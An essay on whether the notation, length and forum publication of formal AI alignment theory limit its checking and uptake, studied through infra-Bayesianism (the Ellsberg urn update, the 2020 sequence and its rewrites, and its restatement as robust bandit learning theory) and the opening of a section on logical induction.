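# How readable formal AI alignment theory is, and how that affects its checking and use

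## What formal alignment theory is, and what could keep it from being used

Formal alignment theory is the mathematical part of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its practitioners write definitions, theorems and proofs about how a system could reason, learn and act, mostly without reference to existing systems. Much of the work first appeared on web forums, in notation its authors invented. This may make it less legible, meaning that a competent reader from outside the author's circle needs more effort to understand and test a result. If the theory has had little influence on mainstream computer science, poor legibility is one of several possible reasons.

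### What the theory is for

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the case for such work in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They argued that even extensive testing cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, because such a system may find strategies that no test anticipated. In one experiment they cite, a search algorithm given the task of making an oscillator instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced that solution.

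They wanted a formal understanding as well as testing, by which they meant a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an account of why this particular system solves it. Theorists can start on the statement now, but the account has to wait until someone builds the system. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. Nobody could run that procedure in full, but later programmers could use it to understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

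One problem from the same agenda starts with Solomonoff induction, an idealized model of learning from the 1960s. In this model, an agent receives one bit at a time and predicts the next. It treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones more weight. The model puts the agent outside the world it is learning about, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside that world. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for a replacement that specifies which environments contain the agent, what "simpler" means among those environments, and how to score the agent's performance. They wanted a definition, and unlike a proof, which is either valid or invalid, a definition can be consistent and still fail to capture what it was meant to.

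### Who writes it and where it appears

Much of the early work happened at MIRI. MIRI and its Agent Foundations team parted ways in June 2024, and Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues continued as independent researchers (MIRI 2024). The Shallow Review's *Theory* page, part of a 2025 survey of technical AI safety, lists nine theoretical agendas, most of them tiny. It puts three full-time people on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning based on worst-case planning), and between one and ten on natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts. Five to ten work on "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a safety method succeeds given enough data and training, and the main group there belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers at Google DeepMind work on the theory of AI debate, in which two systems argue before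 a weaker judge. Another British agency, ARIA, funds teams in category theory and formal verification (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

Eight of the nine agendas have staff estimates, which total between 14 and 73 people. The estimate for reverse engineering neural networks, a single branch of interpretability research, is 100 to 200. These numbers are rough. In a comment on the post that presented the survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a reader from AE Studio, one of the groups it covered, complained that a language model seemed to have invented the titles listed for the group's outputs. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of two, the field is small enough that only a handful of people could check any given proof, whatever its notation. A fair comparison with other fields has to allow for that.

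The work appears in preprints, in conference papers and, especially for the older agendas, on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website. The LessWrong team runs the forum, which shares a database with LessWrong, an older discussion site. The forum opened to the public on 29 October 2018 (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. In 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Others had to submit their work and wait, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it.

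The AI Alignment Forum's founders wanted a forum because journals are slow, and they thought instant publication and voting would work better. The site's page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* describes the votes as a distributed rating of quality, with the words "peer review" in quotation marks. It also welcomes any thought that a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab. That rule is sensible for a conversation but odd for an archive of theorems, which the site is also meant to be. Moderators vet members and submissions strictly, but nobody is required to work through a proof.

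### Checking, building, adopting

People who argue about the influence of this work often treat three outcomes as the same: someone has checked a result, someone has built on it, and someone outside the field has adopted it.

Good evidence that a proof has been checked includes a report from a named person other than the author who went through it, a published correction, or a second proof by a different route. Acceptance of the proof by a machine also counts, with limits that need some explanation. Acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence. The founders of the planned Alignment journal describe reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated, though the founders have a reason to say so because they are promoting a rival venue. Upvotes are almost worthless as evidence of a check, and so is the absence of published corrections, because errors in a paper that nobody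 reads go unreported.

Others have built on a result only if their later work depends on it. Such work could be a theorem that uses the result as a premise, a sharper bound, an algorithm, or a counterexample that forces a new version. A mention in a list of related work does not count. Extensions by the original author show that the research programme is active, but they give little evidence of whether anyone else can contribute to it.

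Adoption outside the field means that people with no stake in alignment use the result for their own purposes, such as in a course, a textbook or an economics paper. Independent rediscovery, where two groups reach the same result without knowing of each other's work, shows that outsiders had a use for the idea but did not get it from the alignment text.

Uptake is the use of a result by others through citation, extension, teaching or application. It includes both building on a result and adopting it. Checking is separate, because referees can confirm a theorem that nobody ever uses, and a concept can spread for years while relying on a flawed proof.

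### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Formalization means writing the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language. A core program called the kernel then verifies every step. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms the author used. A reader can list those axioms with a single command, which also shows whether the author skipped any steps.

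Lean's kernel guarantees only that a theorem as written has a valid proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes this from the question of what the theorem's statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines point out that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it after the Riemann hypothesis. A valid proof of that formula would prove nothing about the actual hypothesis. For famous conjectures, the maintainers of Lean's mathematics library have already confirmed that the formal statement is a correct translation. For anything else, the guidelines call for a Lean expert to compare the formal statement with the claim. Claims in alignment theory nearly always need this comparison, but the field's central terms, such as "agent" or "aligned", have no agreed definition for an expert to compare against.

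The kernel can also be wrong, though rarely. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug. The developers say, in an account skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that they had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Before the fix, a malicious program could have obtained a proof of any theorem, even under the strictest checking procedure the developers recommended, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) release note. This is a small worry for honest authors. A larger limitation is that Lean can certify a proof without making it easier to read, and outsiders may still neither understand nor want the theorem.

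### Five explanations for weak uptake

A piece of alignment theory that has gone unused may be written in private notation. Quite likely it is also long, unrefereed, far from any established problem, and about a subject whose importance readers doubt. These features tend to occur together, so a single neglected theory fits all five explanations below about equally well. Researchers can tell the explanations apart only by finding cases where one feature changes and the others don't, or by learning from readers where they stopped reading.

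**Invented notation** could keep a theory from being used because readers must learn new symbols before they get anything from the paper, and can't use those symbols elsewhere. If this were the main cause, rewriting the same theorem in standard symbols should bring in new readers, even if the rewrite were no shorter and no better motivated. Readers who give up should do so early, among the definitions, and should mention the symbols when asked why. The author's own circle, having learned the notation, should routinely check one another's work, while few others do. It would count against this explanation if outsiders ignored comparable results in ordinary notation just as thoroughly, or if a theory with equally strange symbols had spread anyway.

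**Length and prerequisites.** A reader who knows every symbol in a paper may still lack the month or the two graduate courses needed to follow it. The Alignment journal's founders think a reviewer's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pages, and they plan to pay reviewers accordingly. If length and prerequisites are what stop readers, a shorter version should raise citations even if it keeps the notation, and readers with the right training should finish papers that others can't. A distillation, which is a rewrite meant to make research easier to understand, usually leaves out the long proofs, so it should help more people state what the theorem claims but lead hardly any more to verify it. The effects of notation and length are easy to confuse because defining new symbols takes up pages. Comparing long papers in standard notation with short ones in private notation would help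 separate them.

**Forum publication without paid refereeing.** According to the Alignment journal founders, online work often lacks deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work", and academic institutions give experts no credit for providing it. If that is what holds the theory back, we would expect forum readers to scrutinize popular posts rather than difficult ones, and errors to survive longest in posts with the fewest votes. We would also expect paying a referee to produce a careful reading that would not otherwise have happened. Moving a result to a conference should help too, but that evidence must be interpreted carefully, since authors normally rewrite a paper for submission and submit only their better results.

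A new institute may provide a cleaner test of whether informal publication is an obstacle. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, and that it will bypass peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes and blog posts. If mathematicians read and extend those notes, informal publication cannot be much of an obstacle in itself. However, Tsimerman's name will attract readers that an unknown author would not get, so the result would be easy to interpret only if mathematicians neglected the notes.

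**No link to an existing field.** A paper can use standard notation and still pose a question that no established field studies. A complexity theorist who reads about AI debate recognizes a relative of interactive proofs and knows which theorems to try next. A definition of agency built from scratch gives researchers no such starting point. If this explanation is right, researchers should take up work once it is translated into a problem they recognize, even if the paper is still long and dense, and the citations should come from the field whose terms it uses. Outsiders should also rediscover alignment results under different names, because they would have no reason to search for the alignment version.

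MIRI partly chose this isolation. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to uncrowded problems that ordinary AI research might never solve. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Some later groups have instead drawn on established fields. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda cites the forum work of Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, alongside standard machine learning papers. It turns part of her work into a question any learning theorist could take up, which is whether some way of favouring simple hypotheses lets a computer find the best plan in polynomial time. This is modest adoption, since AISI helps fund Kosoy's programme and the agenda poses a question without yet building on a result. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser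 and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded in 2026 with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, takes cryptography as its model. It aims to define safety the way cryptographers define security, with explicit assumptions and mechanisms that provably meet the definitions. If borrowing an established field's terms is what helps results spread, RESI's results should spread among cryptographers even when the proofs are hard to follow.

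**Doubt that the results matter.** The best evidence for this cause comes from people who understand the work and still decline to use it. If doubt were the main cause, clearer rewrites would change little. Readers would be able to state a theorem correctly and still see no reason to use it, and support would rise and fall with opinions about how soon powerful AI will arrive or whether idealized agents resemble neural networks. MIRI's break with its own theorists looks like an example. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, and Soares had co-written the agenda, so unfamiliar symbols probably didn't put them off. MIRI praised the work and explained that both men had grown pessimistic about its "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

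Their doubt was about time, though, and it has not become widespread. In February 2026 the UK government announced £27 million for AISI's Alignment Project (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round and chose 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Many people evidently think theory is worth funding, but they may not think so of the theory that already exists. Illegibility can also cause doubt, since a reader who can't understand a theorem can't see why it matters. An outsider's indifference is therefore evidence for this explanation only if the outsider got through the proof.

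## Infra-Bayesianism: a theory most readers gave up on

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when it has no complete description of its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it on LessWrong in August 2020, in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They signed it as Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa. Five years later they published some of the same ideas at a leading conference on learning theory, in mostly standard terms. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of the disadvantages of the first one's style.

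### A learner without the right hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each one a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption is reasonable for a game with known rules, but not for the physical world, which contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. No hypothesis the agent can compute describes all of that. Solomonoff induction, the idealized learner in MIRI's agenda, has the same problem. Its hypotheses are all computable but the learner itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains it.

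The problem also arises between equals. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Alice adopts such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

One standard response is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. This works in some simple settings, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, it usually needs an impossible amount of data.

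Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For a stream of bits, a hypothesis might be "every other bit is 0", with no claim about the rest. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the pattern holds. The agent puts no probabilities on the members of the set, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It scores each plan by the worst distribution in the set and chooses the plan with the best score. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for an imagined opponent who picks the worst case.

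A reader of the introduction objected that planning for the worst could paralyse an agent, since something terrible is always possible, such as a meteor killing it at any moment. The answer was that the agent can still put ordinary probabilities on whole hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95% to "the game works normally" and 5% to "anything could happen, including the meteor". Under the second hypothesis every action has the same worst case, so that hypothesis adds the same amount to every action's score and can't affect the choice. The reader replied that a few actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep some value even then. These actions count for little at 5%, but an agent that couldn't put a probability on the meteor would spend much of its time on them.

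### The Ellsberg urn

The theory's hardest technical problem is how to update a set of probability distributions on new evidence. An urn example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows the difficulty.

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Let p be the chance of drawing black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of yellow is then 2/3 − p, and the chance of red is always 1/3. These distributions, one for each p, make up a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions.

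Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $1 without betting. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and wins $1 for a correct guess.

Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to bet on red, it wins on red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p. In the worst case, p = 2/3, its expected winnings are $0.33. If it plans to bet on black, it wins on black or yellow, with probability p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 whatever p is. Its expected winnings are then $0.67, so the agent plans to bet on black.

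Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious update applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black becomes p/(1/3 + p), which is between 0 and 2/3. Red's worst-case chance is now 1/3 and black's is 0, so the agent bets on red, reversing the plan it had made for this case.

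The mistake comes from judging the bet on black by the case p = 0. If p were 0, the urn would hold 60 yellow balls, and the agent would have had a two-thirds chance of collecting a dollar without betting. When the agent made its plan, that chance made up for the lack of black balls, but the separate update leaves it out.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in a simple form. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount called the offset. The value of a payoff f is λ times its average under μ, plus b. Let L equal 1 on the outcomes that remain possible and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoff the agent would have received in each case. The update is then

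(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The agent deletes the excluded outcomes and increases the offset by what they would have been worth. In the urn, the distribution for a given p becomes weights of 1/3 on red and p on black, plus an offset of (2/3 − p) × $1. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − p = 1 − p, and a bet on black is worth p + 2/3 − p = 2/3. These equal the values before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The last step rescales the set so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a certain $1 has value 1, but both conditions already hold here.

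The table shows the worst-case expected winnings from each bet.

| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Before the draw | After updating each distribution separately | After the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Black | $0.67 | $0 | $0.67 |

The drawback of this consistency is that two agents with the same evidence can be right to bet on different colours because of a payment that neither can still receive. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and the infra-Bayesian update leads to the same bet. The updated agent then behaves as if none of the 60 unknown balls were black. The best bet switches to black at a yellow payment of 50 cents, and when yellow pays $1, the updated agent behaves as if all 60 were black. Someone used to Bayes' rule, under which a belief depends only on the prior and the evidence, may well object.

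### How the 2020 sequence wrote it

Diffractor and Vanessa made the same point with a coin and two environments. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In COPY it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". An agent that sees heads and updates each environment separately finds the two answers equally good. If it also counts what it would have earned on tails, "tails" guarantees 0.5 on average and "heads" only 0.25.

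This example is about as easy as the urn, but the general theory that follows is harder. It covers spaces of outcomes that may be infinite. An a-measure is a weighted distribution paired with an offset. An sa-measure also allows negative weights, provided the offset is large enough that no payoff between 0 and 1 has a negative value. For example, a weight of −0.2 on red would be allowed with an offset of 0.2. The authors compare these negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps and drop out of the final results. Inframeasures are sets of sa-measures that meet several further conditions, and infradistributions are inframeasures rescaled as in the urn example. Infrakernels are the counterpart of the rules that move an ordinary random process from one state to the next. A policy is a complete rule for how to act, and a belief function assigns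 each policy a set of sa-measures over whole histories.

Some of this machinery also handles environments that predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Infra-Bayesianism represents the problem as two environments, each with a fixed prediction, and adds a rule that an agent who defies the prediction goes to "Nirvana" and receives an enormous reward. Murphy picks the environment that gives the agent the least reward, so Murphy always picks the one whose prediction is correct. An agent that takes one box then gets $1 million, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. This works, but readers who came for the learning theory had to get through it too.

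Vanessa and Diffractor warned that their infra-Bayesianism sequence "cannot be read in a single sitting" and organized a group reading on a chat server. They put the proofs in separate posts. One proof uses the Michael selection theorem, a topological result about choosing a point from each of many sets in a continuous way, which requires first checking that the space of outcomes is paracompact. They began a later post of miscellaneous results by making the long post *Basic Inframeasure Theory* a mandatory prerequisite. In early 2022, Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, tried to hire someone to explain the theory through a post called *Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism*. Applicants had to be able to understand all of the mathematics, which he described as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and few computer scientists have studied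 all four.

### What readers reported

Demski thought the theory was very promising. Infra-Bayesianism offered guarantees about bad decisions, whereas the guarantees of logical inductors, a rival approach that also copes with a missing hypothesis, are about bad predictions. He had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the write-ups, and was tempted to call the experience "near-universal". He was guessing, but his own case is strong evidence. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, and he still wasn't fluent enough to use the concepts in his own research.

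The people who replied mostly wanted to understand the theory. One had given up after four posts, tried again, and still could not say in words what an inframeasure was, guessing wrongly that it might be a Bayesian model whose events are themselves Bayesian agents. Another, who had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous alignment work, had also given up on the theory. This reader wrote that for someone who didn't already know what the theory was about, "it's not clear it's worth one's time", and that the salary might decide whether such people applied. A third, who had not yet tried the technical sections, wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages because the sequence seemed to put a lot of dull material before the interesting parts.

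Even admirers had trouble understanding infra-Bayesianism. One reader of the introduction called the sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." One of the authors had written a set of exercises from which a reader could reinvent much of the theory, and considered them a better way to learn it than the posts. Improving the exercises required someone to work through the whole set, and feedback had been "a bit sparse".

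The few volunteers who answered an advertisement about a communication problem complained about the size of the posts, the lack of a summary, the shortage of examples and the unclear reward for the effort. Hardly anyone mentioned symbols. If invented notation had been the main obstacle, more of them should have mentioned it, although a reader lost in a long chain of definitions may not be able to tell whether the symbols or the ideas are the problem. Because the volunteers were few and chose to respond to that advertisement, their answers can't show what share of readers gave up.

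### The rewrites

People began re-explaining the theory within five months. Adam Shimi published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* in January 2021. A podcast interview with Kosoy and a newsletter summary by Rohin Shah gave the main idea informally, and one commenter said the podcast was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory* followed in May 2022. A comparison with classical learning theory and *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* appeared on the same day in February 2023. The next month someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* appeared in April. An introduction to reinforcement learning appeared in May 2025 and one to credal sets in August, both for people starting to learn the theory. Demski's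 advertisement also led to a hire who produced some output, according to a one-word reply in the comments.

Diffractor and Vanessa have since added a notice to the top of their introduction saying that they no longer recommend the sequence to newcomers, because it "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". They send readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Some of the sequence's results are not covered anywhere else, so readers who need them still have to learn the obsolete notation.

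On LessWrong, the critical review has 109 points and the non-technical explanation has 70, while the two main technical posts of the sequence have 41 and 22. This suggests that fewer people wanted to learn the theory than wanted to find out whether it was worth learning.

The best sign that the rewrites helped is an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent built by Aryal and colleagues, who describe it as the first proof-of-concept implementation. The fourteen joint first authors and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, did the work through SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. They cite two of Gelb's 2025 texts alongside the original posts. They avoided much of the difficult analysis by allowing only finitely many outcomes and non-negative weights. Their program stores only the corner points of each set, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and never creates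 new corners. In tests with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. It also took only one box in Newcomb's problem.

This group still built something with the old vocabulary, including a-measures and infradistributions. With a better exposition, a simpler special case and a mentor, they could work with the notation. However, they came from within the alignment community, and the paper appeared at a workshop, so their work doesn't show that outsiders would make the same effort.

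### An update rule from 1993

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy wrote in 2020 that they had gone beyond sets of environments because they "could find no good update rule" for them. Two years later, in a comment under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy wrote that the correct rule was already in the literature. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, decision theorists in economics, had published it in 1993. Their version used no a-measures and treated beliefs as rankings of possible actions, but she called the result equivalent. She said the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along with consequences such as the treatment of Newcomb-like problems.

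Another commenter had just told a confused reader that the theory's advantage over ordinary sets of distributions was its update rule. That commenter knew the theory well enough to explain it but was mistaken about which part was new. A reader trained in economics could have corrected this early on, but only after seeing that the offset in an sa-measure played the same role as something in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rankings. The alignment authors had also missed the connection because the vocabulary was different.

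The title of the 1993 paper, "Updating Ambiguous Beliefs", shows the difficulty, because economists say "ambiguity" where Kosoy and Appel said "Knightian uncertainty" or used the prefix "infra". Economists had also applied ambiguity to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* cites both Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper and a 2012 article by Christopher Anderson on ambiguity aversion in such problems.

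Kosoy's comment named a second overlap, with machine learning. Yi Tian and three co-authors had proved a regret bound for a player who faces an unknown opponent in a zero-sum game. A regret bound limits how much worse a learner does than the best strategy it could have followed. Kosoy pointed out that their theorem can also be read as a bound for an infra-Bayesian version of a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment that moves between states as the agent acts. An opponent who picks the worst next state is mathematically the same as Murphy. Tian's group was studying learning among several agents and proved the result without any of the 2020 definitions.

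In the same comment thread, Kosoy doubted that a good update rule had been necessary. Good learning algorithms seemed to her more important in practice, and she had only begun to work on them. Her early results suggested that these algorithms would need a narrower class of objects than the sequence had defined.

### The restatement as learning theory

The first paper along these lines was Kosoy's master's thesis, which she posted in May 2024 as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Each option, or "arm", of a bandit problem comes with a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set in every round. She also described the setting as a two-player zero-sum game, the kind of translation that the $500 prize had been offered for a year earlier. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received a version in November 2024 and published it,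 after revisions, under the same title (Kosoy, 2025). The more general treatment, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), appeared at COLT, the main conference on the theory of machine learning.

Suppose the learner in the urn example doesn't know how many balls are red. In each round it bets either on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow" and then sees the ball. The share of red balls stays fixed, but an adversary may change the mix of black and yellow every round. When a third of the balls are red, "black or yellow" guarantees an average of 2/3 of a dollar per round, and "red or yellow" guarantees only 1/3. The benchmark over 900 rounds is therefore $600, and regret is the benchmark minus the learner's expected winnings. The learner has to find out the share of red but doesn't have to predict the adversary. If regret grows like the square root of the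 number of rounds, playing 100 times as long makes total regret only ten times as large, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Very little of the 2020 vocabulary survives in these papers:

| 2020 sequence | Meaning | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Infradistribution | A set of weighted distributions with offsets | Credal set, or "imprecise belief": a closed convex set of ordinary distributions |
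| a-measure, sa-measure | One weighted distribution with its offset | Dropped |
| Murphy | Whoever picks the worst case | "Nature" or "the adversary" |
| Belief function | Assigns a set of sa-measures to each policy | "Model" or "hypothesis": assigns a credal set to each action |
| Nirvana trick | Huge reward for defying a prediction | Dropped |

The COLT paper changed Kosoy's new name, "imprecise" bandits, to "robust" bandits. It took the adjective from robust Markov decision processes, an established topic.

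Appel and Kosoy could drop the offsets because their learner commits to a complete action in each round and never reconsiders halfway through, so the reversal in the Ellsberg example can't happen. For tasks with many steps, they treat the choice of a policy for the whole episode as a single action. An agent that has to revise its beliefs in the middle of an episode would still need the old machinery, or Gilboa and Schmeidler's, but readers interested only in regret bounds could have skipped most of the earlier work.

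The COLT paper builds on a tool from learning theory, the "decision-estimation coefficient" defined by Dylan Foster and his colleagues, which measures how well a learner can balance earning rewards now against gathering information. Appel and Kosoy extend it to models that assign a set of distributions to each action. Their algorithm forms its beliefs with a simulated prediction market, an idea they took partly from work on logical inductors. Each hypothesis has a bettor who would profit reliably if the hypothesis were true and the market's forecasts kept violating it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, which prevents any bettor from profiting forever.

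The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but together they determine which problems a learner can solve with regret that grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to some fixed power below 1. For robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy use a different method to reach the same square-root growth as Kosoy's thesis, and their bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square. They also improve the bound of Tian and his colleagues from growth like T^(2/3) to growth like T^(1/2), where T is the number of episodes. This improvement applies only when T is large, and their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. To support their choice of benchmark, they cite a proof by Tian's group that comparison with the best action in hindsight can produce regret exponential in the length of an episode.

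In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak studied efficiency in a case where an unknown set of linear equations limits what the adversary can do. Their simplest algorithm plays one arm for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an estimate of the region of averages the adversary can produce, and enlarges that region whenever a new average falls outside it. It then picks the arm whose worst case within the region is best. With blocks of length n, regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n, and the best choice of n gives T^(2/3). A refined version runs in polynomial time and achieves regret of √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely.

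The new papers are long, with Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper at 83 pages and the journal article at 75. The COLT paper also uses some unusual symbols, including a bow tie for an agent interacting with an environment. The changes were in the choice of problem and the field it was linked to. The COLT paper's main text never uses the word "infra-Bayesian", and its 27 references do not include the 2020 sequence. Its examples are a household robot, a self-driving car and a stock portfolio, and the introduction does not discuss alignment. This suggests that a link to an existing field mattered more than being short in getting the work refereed. It is a single case, though, and the work also had new and more concrete theorems.

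### Use outside alignment

Learning theorists have at least engaged with the restated version. In the acknowledgments of *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a related paper, Kosoy thanks the learning theorist Shay Moran for suggesting two approaches, one of which was to imitate a known reduction for learning when no available hypothesis is correct. He could hardly have made that suggestion about sa-measures. Kosoy and Pathak also point to a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which a hypothesis allows several labels for each example. The learner competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not which label the adversary will pick. This framework applies the idea behind robust bandits to classification, so learning theorists have a use for that idea under other names.

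The clearest use of the original posts comes from the theory of programming languages. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) design a small language with two sources of uncertainty: a fair coin, and a draw from an urn whose contents are completely unknown. They consider a program that flips the coin to choose between two branches, each of which uses a draw from the urn. The first branch gives red or green, and the second gives red or blue. An even mix of red and blue is possible if the branches make separate draws, but not if they share one. They show that two natural rules for rearranging programs make these cases indistinguishable, and they solve the problem by naming every unknown draw.

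Liell-Cock and Staton cite two of the LessWrong posts on inframeasures and one on a later extension of the theory. All three appear in a list of machine-learning work that uses imprecise probability, and none of the paper's theorems depends on them. By the standard set out earlier, the paper mentions the theory but doesn't build on it. Liell-Cock and Staton also had contact with Appel and Kosoy, whom they thank for discussions at workshops that ARIA held in 2023 and 2024. ARIA paid for part of the research and has also funded Appel and Kosoy.

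## Logical induction: a long paper with a short version

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, all then at MIRI, defined the idea and showed that a computer program can meet the definition. The paper is at least 127 pages long and uses a lot of invented notation. Even so, one reader of infra-Bayesianism contrasted it with logical induction, because the short version of logical induction was enough to get the main idea.

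### Doubts that thinking can settle

Probability theory works well for uncertainty that observation can resolve, such as how a coin landed. But it leaves no room for doubt about something that can be settled by calculation alone, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem by 1950.

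Mathematicians become more or less confident in a conjecture without waiting for a proof. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, but they had no theory of how much more. Probability theory requires that a statement be no more probable than anything it implies. Earlier writers had proposed suspending this rule until someone proves the implication in question, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

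Without an agreed solution, people had mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The 2016 paper collects 17 of them, including some that no computable procedure can satisfy together. Its authors designed their algorithm to have only two of these properties: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They found that ten others follow from those two.

### The criterion

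Philosophers have long used bets to test whether beliefs are rational. Suppose someone gives heads and tails a probability of 1/3 each. They should be willing to sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails, for about 33 cents each. They collect about 67 cents and are certain to pay out a dollar. A set of bets that each seem fair to the person accepting them, but together guarantee that person a loss, is called a Dutch book. Anyone who knows a theorem that a reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book against that reasoner, so only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics would be completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for safety only against bettors with limited computing time.

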